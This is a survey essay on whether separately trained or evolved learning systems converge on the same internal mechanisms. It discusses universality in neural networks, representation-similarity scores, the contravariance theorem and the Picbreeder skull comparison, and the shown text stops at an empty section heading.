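# Do Independently Searched Learning Algorithms Converge on the Same Internal Mechanisms?

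## What counts as an independent search and as the same mechanism

In machine learning, convergence is the tendency of separately run searches to find similar solutions. Nearly every modern learning system comes from a search. Engineers define a space of candidates and a way to score them, and a computer searches that space until it finds a candidate that scores well. Very different searches have found some of the same solutions. Programs evolved from nothing have become small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Image networks of many designs contain detectors for edges and curves. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face have arranged those numbers in a circle.

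For neural networks, this idea is called universality. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform an identifiable computation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain why universality matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute. If universality largely holds, a detailed analysis of one network should apply to others, and researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits. If low-level details differ completely from network to network, spending months analyzing them by hand makes little sense.

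Whether two searches have converged depends on how separate they were to begin with, and on what counts as the same solution.

### Three kinds of search

Evolutionary program search mutates programs and keeps the better ones. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to programs that are learning algorithms. Each program has three parts: Setup prepares a small memory, Predict turns an input into a prediction, and Learn updates the memory once the correct answer is available. The search varies the lines of code in all three. Every line applies one of 65 operations to numbers, vectors and matrices in the memory. *AutoML-Zero* uses the kind of operations people learn by high school and deliberately leaves out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

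The search starts with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it draws about ten programs at random from a population of 100 to 1,000, copies the best one, and usually changes the copy at random by inserting or deleting a line, rewriting a whole part, or altering one argument of a line. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population. Besides the list of operations, the designers fix the tasks (mostly telling apart two classes of tiny images), the measure of error, and the loop that runs each program. That loop feeds in training examples one at a time, calls Predict before Learn, and gives the correct answer only to Learn. Even for a trivial task, good programs can be as rare as one in 10¹² in this search space.

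Neural architecture search automates a narrower choice, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, define it as one search inside another:

minimise L_val(w\*(a), a) over architectures a in A, where w\*(a) is the w that minimises L_train(w, a).

The inner search trains the weights w of a candidate architecture a in the usual way. The outer search looks for the architecture with the lowest error on held-out data. Designers hold fixed the data, the training procedure and the search space A, which is the set of architectures the search can reach. In the most popular version, the search designs only a small block of operations, called a cell, and stacks copies of it in a skeleton that the designers drew beforehand. NASNet, the first modern space of this type, contains 10³⁵ architectures, but people chose its shape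 and took the idea of repeated blocks from successful hand-designed networks.

Ordinary training varies the weights alone. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list its ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, a task (in practice a measure of error L) and a learning rule with random starting weights. The simplest learning rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

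where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. People choose every one of these ingredients before the run begins. What remains open is the seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Degrees of independence

Two runs are independent if neither uses the other's intermediate results. By this standard, a whole AutoML-Zero experiment is a single search. Real and colleagues typically ran 100 to 1,000 processes at once, but these kept exchanging programs through a central server. The candidates within many architecture searches also depend on one another, because similar architectures share trained weights to save computing time.

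Runs that pass the test may still have a great deal in common.

| Pair of independent runs | What they share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds of one network | Architecture, data, measure of error, learning rule | Starting weights, order of the data |
| Two architectures trained on the same data | Data, measure of error, usually the learning rule | Arrangement of layers, all weights |
| An image network and a language network | Gradient descent, often the type of architecture | Data, measure of error |
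| Two evolutionary runs with one list of operations | Operations, tasks, the loop that runs the programs | The random mutations |
| An evolved program and a trained network | At most the tasks and the designers' idea of what learning is | Search method, search space |

A match between two runs may come from anything in the middle column. If two seeds agree, the cause could be the task, the architecture or the learning rule, and the agreement alone does not show which. Agreement between an evolved program and a trained network rules out more of these explanations, but not all of them, because Real and colleagues modelled the division into Predict and Learn on existing practice in machine learning.

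Mismatches, unlike matches, are most informative between closely related searches. Gurnee and colleagues assume that changing the seed is the smallest possible change to a training run. If so, the similarity between networks trained from different seeds is a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect when the architecture or data also change.

Language models have made it harder to judge whether two searches are independent. Classical evolutionary search randomly edits a program's text or structure, whereas newer systems prompt a language model to write the changed version, as *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) raises the possibility that such a model steers programs towards structures that are common in its training data. Gradient descent, for example, appears often in published code. If two runs that used the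 same language model both produced it, the most likely common cause would be the published code the model was trained on, even if the runs exchanged no code.

Independent runs are also needed to estimate how often a search ends in the same place, which one successful run cannot show. FunSearch, a 2024 evolutionary system that uses a language model to generate mutations, is known for a result on the cap set problem, which concerns sets of points with no three in a line. According to the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 independent runs reached that result.

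### Four levels of sameness

A mechanism is the sequence of steps by which a system turns inputs into outputs, as distinct from the outputs themselves. Two systems match in their outputs if they give the same answers to the same inputs. They match in their abstract algorithm if they follow the same steps, even if different parts carry them out. They match in representation if they encode their inputs in similar patterns of internal activity. The strictest match is in the exact weights or lines of code. Gurnee and colleagues make similar distinctions, following the levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed for the brain. At the lowest level, though, they look for single components that do the same specialised job in two networks, which is a looser match than equal weights. They also point out that matches at any level are usually a matter of degree.

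A network small enough to check by hand shows how the levels come apart. Let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise; many neural networks apply this function in every layer. Then the absolute value of a number is

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x).

Written as a network, this formula has one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights out of them are 1. For x = 3, the hidden units hold 3 and 0, and the output is 3. For x = −2, they hold 0 and 2, and the output is 2. The algorithm separates the positive part of the number from the negative part and adds their sizes.

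Swapping the hidden units changes the incoming weights to −1 and 1, and for x = 3 the units then hold 0 and 3. The list of weights is different, but the computation is the same because the order of the units is arbitrary. A layer of n units with distinct weights has n! such orderings.

Next, go back to the original order and rescale one unit. Since relu(x/2) is half of relu(x),

|x| = 2 relu(x/2) + relu(−x).

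The first unit now has an incoming weight of 1/2 and an outgoing weight of 2. For x = 3 its activation is 1.5, and the network's output is still 3. Any positive factor would work in place of 2, so every network built from relu units belongs to an infinite family with different weights and identical outputs. All three versions of the absolute-value network use the same mechanism, but comparing raw weights would count them as three different solutions. Requiring equal weights is therefore a poor test of convergence unless one first removes such swaps and rescalings.

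A lookup table can produce the same outputs as the network by a different mechanism. A table that stores the answers 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 for the whole numbers from −3 to 3 matches the network on those seven inputs, but it finds a row and copies the entry, without splitting or adding anything. The outputs differ at x = 4, where the network gives 4 and the table has no entry. Other mechanisms match the network on every input. For example, √(x²) equals |x| for every real number, but it is computed by squaring and taking a root. The existence of many mechanisms for one behaviour is called degeneracy.

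To avoid testing the same algorithm twice, Real and colleagues recorded each program's predictions after ten training and ten validation steps and reused the old score whenever the predictions matched, even if the code was different. This made their search about four times faster, but it counted different mechanisms as the same whenever their early predictions matched. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) state in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ in some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar representations, and may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

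### Scores for comparing representations

To compare representations, researchers run the same n inputs through two networks and record the activity of one layer in each. This gives two tables of numbers, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) emphasizes that the tables may have different widths and that no dimension of one network has a known counterpart in the other. Similarity scores are therefore designed to ignore certain differences between the tables. Four such scores recur in the literature on convergence.

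Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network so that the two sums are as correlated as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. The score stays the same if either network's activity is shifted by a constant or changed by any reversible linear operation, such as rotating it, mixing neurons or stretching some directions more than others.

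Centred kernel alignment starts within each network. It subtracts each neuron's average, takes the dot product of every pair of inputs as a measure of how alike the network makes them, and compares the two resulting n × n tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who introduced it for this purpose, give the linear version as

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

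where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It ignores rotation, reflection, the order of the neurons, shifts, and any rescaling that applies to the whole layer equally. Unequal stretching lowers it.

Nearest-neighbour overlap finds the k other inputs closest to each input in each network, then averages the share of these neighbours that the networks have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare image and language networks. The measure depends only on which inputs are neighbours, so the distances need not agree, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes.

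The best-rotation score, or orthogonal Procrustes distance, is the distance left between two clouds of points after rotating and reflecting one to bring it as close as possible to the other. A score of zero means a perfect fit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) contrasts it with linear regression, which allows any linear map between the two networks. The best-rotation score ignores only rotations, reflections and reorderings, so a uniform change of size counts as a difference unless researchers normalise the activity first.

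The table below compares the hidden activity of the original absolute-value network with that of its two altered versions on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2.

| Score | Hidden units swapped | One unit halved |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation (1 = same) | 1 | 1 |
| Centred kernel alignment (1 = same) | 1 | 0.97 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 (1 = same) | 1 | 1 |
| Best rotation, distance left over (0 = same) | 0 | 1.12 |

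The swap doesn't affect any of the scores, but the halved unit affects some of them, although the mechanism has not changed. A claim that two networks "have the same representation" is therefore incomplete without the score and the inputs used, since both can change the result. A high score also doesn't establish that the networks share an algorithm. To show that, researchers have to trace the algorithm's steps and check that altering a component changes the output as the proposed mechanism predicts.

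### Strong and weak universality

Much of this tracing concerns transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes how much weight one position should give to the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to that position's vector. Between the attention steps, small networks called multilayer perceptrons transform the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no operation in the residual stream singles out particular axes, so two transformers could hold the same information in vectors that are rotated relative to each other.

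Barez and colleagues also separate two versions of the universality hypothesis. Weak universality holds that networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring computational patterns, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality holds that the internal representations themselves converge. The swapped and rescaled absolute-value networks would satisfy the strong version under canonical correlation, while the network and √(x²) fail even the weak one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) states the strong hypothesis more fully, as the claim that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. Because this version is limited to similar techniques, even strong universality makes no prediction about an evolved program or a future system that learns by some other method.

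### Four views of convergence

One view, which Huh and colleagues defend for representations, is that broad and demanding tasks have few good solutions, so capable systems end up with the same one. A second view is that many mechanisms would solve the task, and the starting point and the rule for taking steps determine which one the search finds. A third view, which draws on the experiments in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), is that networks from separate runs share an abstract algorithm but use different representations to carry it out. A fourth view is that the same solutions keep appearing because designers built the parts for them into the search space. White and colleagues acknowledge this risk when they write that too much built-in human knowledge makes truly novel architectures less likely.

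## The view that the task decides the mechanism

If demanding tasks have few good solutions, then the starting weights, and to some extent the architecture, have little effect on which mechanism a network learns. The first evidence for this view came from comparisons of image networks, and since 2026 theorems have also supported it.

### Matching units between image networks

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained the same image classifier four times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting from different random weights each time. The classifier's design closely followed AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The four trained networks were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether networks that perform so similarly also contain the same detectors.

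They recorded how strongly each unit responded across the whole validation set. A unit here is one pattern detector, which the network applies at every position in the image. They then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another to find each unit's closest match. Correlation ignores the scale of a unit's activity, so two units that differed only in scale would still match.

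| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with a partner correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 83% |
| 2 | 256 | 63% |
| 3 | 384 | 37% |
| 4 | 384 | 8% |
| 5 | 256 | 25% |

By this count, the two networks share most of their first layer and very little of their fourth. Some units may go unmatched because the count only pairs single units. If one network covers the variety of human faces with six units and the other with five, at least one unit has no counterpart. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit's activity from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many. A good balance between accuracy and using few units took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the upper three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, either because the networks differ there or because the fitting failed.

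Li and colleagues concluded that some features appear reliably in every network and others don't. Their networks had the same architecture and data, so the table should be close to a best case for unit-by-unit matching. Later comparisons of whole layers support the view more strongly. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) review this work in *Contravariance Theory* and report that centred kernel alignment reliably identifies corresponding layers across seeds and architectures. Unit-by-unit scores in recent large comparisons are also clearly above chance, but this is a much weaker result than a one-to-one match.

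### Detectors that recur across architectures

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called their universality hypothesis speculative and saw a weakness in relying on correlation to test it. A fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs, so their responses could correlate highly even though they detect different things. The researchers proposed working out what a feature detects and which weights produce it, then looking for the same feature and weight pattern in other networks.

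Olah and colleagues' main example was the curve detector, a unit that responds to a curved boundary in one orientation. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a family of these units covers every orientation. Each one combines simpler line and curve detectors, with positive weights laid out along the shape of the curve. They understood this circuit well enough to set all its weights by hand and get units that behaved much like the trained ones. They found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network.

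High-low frequency detectors are units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth, coarse patterns on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find them, so they are unlikely to have imagined them. A follow-up article, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), describes 15 in one layer of InceptionV1 and similar ones in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The article also breaks down the incoming weights in several networks. In each one, the detectors combine a general detector for fine texture and another for coarse texture, with opposite signs on the two sides. Other circuits could have produced the same responses, so the matching weights are evidence of a shared mechanism as well as a shared feature.

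Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. It covered a couple of low-level features in convolutional networks, all trained on photographs. They said a much stronger test would be to find a feature in artificial networks first and then discover it in an animal's brain. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, have since found something close to this in mice. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and trained a network to predict how individual neurons would respond. For each neuron, they then designed 20 images that differed as much as possible but that the network predicted would all excite it strongly. When they showed these images to the same mice, the 500 neurons tested responded about 75% as strongly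 as they did to their single best image, compared with a predicted 85%. Many neurons had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded best to a fixed, coarser pattern, while the other responded to almost any crop of a finer texture. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that both help find object boundaries.

The parallel concerns what the neurons respond to, and the mouse brain may still build its detectors differently. Brains and convolutional networks are also not wholly separate designs, since the idea that the visual cortex combines simple detectors into more complex ones inspired the networks' architecture, as Ding and colleagues note.

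More recent comparisons of circuits give mixed support for this view. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compares pairs of large vision models and finds that a shared core, typically a few hundred features per pair, keeps 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. The shared features are therefore nearly sufficient for the task, although each model may have other ways of doing it. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. Qwen models consistently rely on a few attention heads that write the relevant signal, while in other families the information emerges much earlier and is spread across many components. Since the task was the same, differences in architecture or training must have influenced the mechanism.

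Networks have become more alike in design, which is a further difficulty for this view. Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have appeared more often as deep learning has scaled up and settled on best practices. Harder tasks could explain this trend, but so could the shared practices.

### Why a hard task might leave few solutions

The main theoretical argument for this view is the contravariance principle, which *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) proposed to explain why trained networks resemble brains. Many networks of a given size can do an easy task, so two picked at random may have little in common. Harder tasks rule out more networks. Few can do a very hard task, so any two that can are likely to be similar in important respects.

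As it stands, the argument has a gap, because a small set of solutions can still contain two that are nothing alike. It also leaves "hard" and "similar" undefined. Yamins and Nayebi supply definitions and prove a version of the principle for networks in which every layer computes

z = Wh + b

from the previous layer's output h, then applies relu to each entry of z. (They also treat softplus, a smooth relative of relu.) Their proof uses two degrees of similarity. Two networks are linearly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant turns one network's z into the other's on every input, without losing information. They are aligned unit by unit if each unit in one equals a unit in the other, apart from scale.

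To measure difficulty, Yamins and Nayebi count the units that a task forces into use. A unit is used if its value is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. For layer ℓ, the difficulty m_ℓ(ε) is the smallest number of used units with which a network of the given architecture can get its error down to ε. Now suppose that networks A and B are linearly aligned at layer ℓ and at the next layer, and that A's error is at most ε. Then

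share of A's units with an exact counterpart in B ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ,

where d_ℓ is the number of units in A's layer. If a task forces 80 of 100 units into use, at least 80% of A's units have counterparts.

The proof for relu depends on its bend at zero. Suppose a layer of A holds two numbers, x and y, while B holds x + y and x − y. The two layers are linearly aligned because each pair is a linear function of the other. After relu, A can pass on only combinations of relu(x) and relu(y), which bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, while B's outputs bend along x + y = 0 and x − y = 0. A linear map can't move these bends, so the networks can't be linearly aligned at the next layer. If A and B are aligned at both layers, their used units must bend in the same places and therefore match.

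This theorem starts from networks that are linearly aligned at two neighbouring layers. Yamins and Nayebi prove another that requires linear alignment only at the final layer, but also requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. Working backwards one layer at a time, they show that the networks must then match unit by unit in the earlier layers as well, except for a set of weights with zero volume. They conclude that convergent evolution between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable".

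Real networks are never perfectly aligned, so there is also an approximate version. If e is the mismatch at the final layer, the share of units in an earlier layer of width d that match to accuracy θ is at least

1 − e²P / ((1 − θ)²d).

Here P is the product of L² over the steps between the two layers, and L limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step backwards. For example, suppose d = 100, θ = 0.9, and the mismatch at most doubles in each of five steps, so P = 4⁵ = 1,024. The bound then guarantees that about 90% of the units match if the final mismatch is 0.01, but it is negative and guarantees nothing if the final mismatch is 0.05. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these constants for standard architectures, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees in practice.

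The case for inevitability depends most on minimality. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks may not be far from minimal, because larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They acknowledge that someone still has to test this, for example by removing units or retraining narrower networks. They also assume that training does not favour the exceptional weights for which the theorem fails. They see no reason why it would, but these weights could still matter if training led to them, even though they form a set of zero volume.

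The low match rates that Li and colleagues found in the upper layers fit poorly with the theorem's conclusion. Those networks probably did not meet its conditions, either because they had spare units or because their layers were not closely aligned to begin with. Other evidence supports the link with task difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 experiment on recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step. Harder tasks made the networks' internal dynamics more similar across seeds, while their weights became more different. For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts unit-by-unit matches inside the multilayer perceptrons and a corresponding match between attention heads, but only linear alignment in the residual stream.

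### Natural summaries of the world

Another argument for convergence is based on the structure of the world. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are nearly enough to predict its effect on the other side of a room. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarized this way, and that a wide range of learning systems will find the same summaries. This would explain convergence even between systems with different tasks, which is also the subject of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

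Wentworth's formal version of such a summary is called a natural latent. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose someone picks a coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time and flips it in two batches of 1,000. Either batch is enough to identify the coin's bias almost with certainty, and anyone who already knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other. These two properties make the bias a natural latent, up to a negligible error.

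Any two natural latents for the same X₁ and X₂ must contain the same information. If M is any variable that satisfies mediation, then X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is known. A natural latent Λ is, by redundancy, a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so it must be independent of itself once M is known. This is possible only if M determines Λ. If M is also a natural latent, then Λ determines M by the same reasoning.

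However, natural latents do not always exist. If each batch is a single flip, it cannot reveal which coin was used, so no summary satisfies both conditions. The argument also assumes that both observers assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ and that both use a natural latent. Even then, it establishes only that they have the same information. One system might store the coin's identity in a single unit while another spreads it over hundreds, and they might work it out by different steps. The hypothesis therefore gives much more reason to expect shared concepts than shared circuits.

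### Do robust networks agree more?

If more demanding tasks make networks more alike, then adding a demand to a task should have the same effect. Researchers have tried this with adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand small changes to an input designed to cause errors. Jones and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper "If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All" that robust networks for a given task learn similar representations regardless of architecture or starting weights.

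Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, re-examined this claim with more datasets and four similarity scores. On ImageNet, representations became more similar on all four scores as robustness increased. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, only the nearest-neighbour score rose significantly. The networks' predictions about ordinary photographs agreed less often as robustness increased.

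Klabunde and colleagues also tested whether networks rely on the same properties of an image. They altered a photograph from one class until it produced almost the same internal activity in a network as a photograph from another class. This adds the properties that the network uses, but not others that merely tend to occur alongside them. They then gave the altered image to a second network. Its representation and predictions were closer to the first network's when both networks were robust, and this held across the datasets. The disagreements on ordinary photographs arose mainly in the final classification layer, and retraining that layer reduced them.

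These results support a limited version of the view, that an added demand makes networks rely on more similar properties but does not make them behave the same way. They are not a clean test of the contravariance principle, which applies to networks that do a hard task well. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so these networks may have faced a harder task and done it less well.

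### Evidence that would count against the view

If the task decides the mechanism, networks with the same architecture should become more alike as the task gets harder, and the seed should matter less. Making networks smaller should have a similar effect, because it removes spare units that could differ without affecting performance.

Different mechanisms on an easy task are only weak evidence against the view. Its defenders could argue, for instance, that comparing two numbers is too simple to force large language models into one solution. But they would then need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on how similar the solutions are. Otherwise, they could dismiss any mismatch by calling the task easy. One possible measure is the number of units the task requires, which researchers could estimate by narrowing a layer until retraining no longer restores performance.

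The strongest evidence against this view would be a hard task that networks perform equally well using different algorithms, even after researchers remove nearly all their spare units. A single pair of such networks might be one of the rare exceptions the theorem allows, but if different seeds regularly produced such pairs, the task would not be deciding the mechanism.

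## The view that the path of the search decides the mechanism

If a task has many good solutions, the one a search reaches may depend on where it starts, which steps it takes and what it finds along the way. The clearest evidence would be two searches of the same space that end with the same behaviour but different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison using a picture of a skull.

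### Two networks that draw the same skull

The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from the pixel's coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant. A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Visitors could also publish pictures for others to continue breeding from. The networks started small and grew, because mutations added units and connections as well as changing weights. Visitors had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting.

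These networks are unusually easy to inspect because researchers can display a hidden unit's activity at every pixel as a picture, which shows how the unit responds to every input in the task.

Kumar and colleagues wanted gradient descent to search a space that contained the evolved solution. The evolved network was an irregular graph with connections that skipped layers, and gradient descent failed to learn the skull on that graph from any of three seeds. They therefore converted the graph into an ordinary layered network. The conversion places each unit in a layer after the units it depends on and adds extra units to copy values forward where a connection skips layers. Each original unit keeps its function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve, so the layered network computes exactly what the evolved one did.

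The researchers then gave this layered architecture new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel in a 256 × 256 image of the skull. The trained network's picture looks the same as the original.

The two networks look very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists to the output. Different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the network's activity patterns are distinct, and the rest are copies. In the trained network, most units show irregular patchworks of fine detail, and left-right symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers without it. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved representation unified and factored because it encodes each regularity once and keeps separate features apart. They call the trained one fractured and entangled.

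They also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes an eye wink. Most changes keep the skull symmetric and recognizable. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks the symmetry.

The absolute-value function shows how this test can provide evidence about a mechanism. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) handles positive and negative inputs separately, so multiplying its first term by 1.5 raises the output for 2 to 3 but leaves the output for −2 at 2. The formula √(x²) handles both with one computation, so multiplying it by 1.5 raises both outputs to 3. Similarly, a change that affects both halves of the skull together suggests that they share a computation.

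### Is the symmetry hidden in the trained network?

A network can spread a feature across many units, so looking at single units might miss an orderly representation. Kumar and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which rotates a layer's activity so the new axes follow the directions of greatest variation. The trained network looked slightly more organized along these axes, but still nothing like the evolved one.

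Since some other rotation might have worked better, the researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. They picked a random column of weights and moved it in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved network still produced meaningful, symmetric variations, while the trained one still produced distortions. Networks trained by gradient descent also had disorderly internals when the picture was a butterfly or an apple, and for all three pictures when the researchers used ordinary ReLU units throughout.

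These checks make it unlikely that the difference comes from how the researchers viewed the networks. But the judgments of order and disorder are mostly visual, and the paper shows selected weight changes. Kumar and colleagues say they chose examples that showed both networks at their best, and they published the full set.

### Was it the path?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of discovery explains the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything like a skull did. A face with eyes and a mouth came next. Later networks inherited these regularities and built on them. Gradient descent optimized for the finished skull from the beginning, so it could fit the left and right sides separately without capturing what they had in common.

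The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the two searches differed in many ways besides their order of discovery. The evolved network grew from a small one, and each unit's function could evolve too. A single bell-curve unit applied to the horizontal coordinate gives equal values on the left and right, and any unit that takes only symmetric inputs is also symmetric. People, who tend to like symmetry, also chose which networks became parents.

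In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same kind of evolution as Picbreeder, but without human selection, to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. Evolution alone therefore does not guarantee a compact solution. However, a larger network is only indirect evidence of a fractured one, and removing the human breeders changed both the path of the search and the preferences that guided it.

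A compact evolved network had already produced each target picture, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. An ordinary photograph might have no such solution. The three pictures were also among Picbreeder's notable successes, so they are a poor guide to how often evolution produces orderly networks.

Defenders of the view that the task decides the mechanism can reply that this task is too simple to test their view. It consists of one picture, and training covers every pixel, so there are no unseen cases on which a network that represented symmetry would do better. The layered network also has far more capacity than the 24 distinct patterns require. The contravariance principle predicts similar mechanisms when a task is hard and networks have little spare capacity, and the skull task meets neither condition. The experiment shows that identical outputs can come from very different mechanisms,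 but it leaves open whether this still happens on demanding tasks.

### Getting orderly networks from gradient descent

Two follow-up studies have partly succeeded in producing orderly internals with gradient descent, which is some evidence that such internals do not require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's wiring and gave the remaining weights new random values. With suitable settings, training then produced partly symmetric hidden units. Defenders of the path view can answer that the wiring came from the evolutionary path, so the retrained network kept some of that history.

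That answer doesn't cover another experiment by Do and colleagues, which began with a dense network. They repeatedly looked for pairs of units in the same layer with nearly identical activity, removed one unit from each pair, and retrained the rest. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units became visibly more symmetric. To measure the effect, they changed each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Removing similar units always scored above zero, while three other pruning methods scored zero at the same size. The score is rough because a weight that has no effect on the picture also passes.

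Network size mattered in a simpler task that required combining three stripe patterns. Random starts led to specialized units most often when layers were six units wide, and less often as layers became wider. This fits the idea that spare capacity lets solutions differ. Do and colleagues go further and argue that, at the ideal size, nearly all good solutions are orderly, so every start should lead to one. Their own calculation doesn't support this, because it puts the orderly share at just 0.26% for this task and width.

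The other follow-up changes what training rewards. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, add a second network that tries to compress the main network's activity and then reconstruct it. In one version, it must squeeze each unit's entire activity picture into two numbers. The main network then minimizes

L = L_task + λL_rebuild,

where L_task is the error in the drawing, L_rebuild is the error in the reconstruction, and λ sets how much the reconstruction counts. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this penalty favours them. The second network also learns mainly from the activity it already reconstructs well, which prevents it from simply adapting to the messiest patterns.

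With this penalty, gradient descent learned to draw the butterfly with more regular and symmetric units, though not from every seed. The successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who worked on both this study and the original skull comparison, had suspected that orderly networks might need open-ended search. The new paper interprets the penalty as pulling gradient descent onto a better path. But the penalty also changes which solutions score well, so the result fits at least as well with the view that the task decides the mechanism.

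Ordinary training can also produce regular internals when a task includes unseen cases. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. They used weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights a little at each step, but no reconstruction penalty. The network fitted its training problems within 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the others. By then the activity of its units was highly regular, and traces of those patterns were visible much earlier. Gradient descent doesn't always leave a network fractured, and it may have done so on the skull task partly because that task didn't require the network to generalize.

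### Does the problem extend to large models?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. They asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to add up pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right in all three trials. When they asked the same question about chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong in all three. They interpret this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for the same sum. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but we can't tell from this whether its mechanisms had merged or it had learned more cases.

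The later evidence is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues cite studies that found orderly shapes in language models' representations of colours, counting and days of the week. They also cite a 2026 result in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't alter its meaning. Their own experiments used only small networks, and they leave language models to future work. Inconsistent answers are weak evidence because a single mechanism can fail when it receives a poorly encoded input. Testing the role of the path would require large models that reached the same ability by different routes.

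### Changing only the order of training

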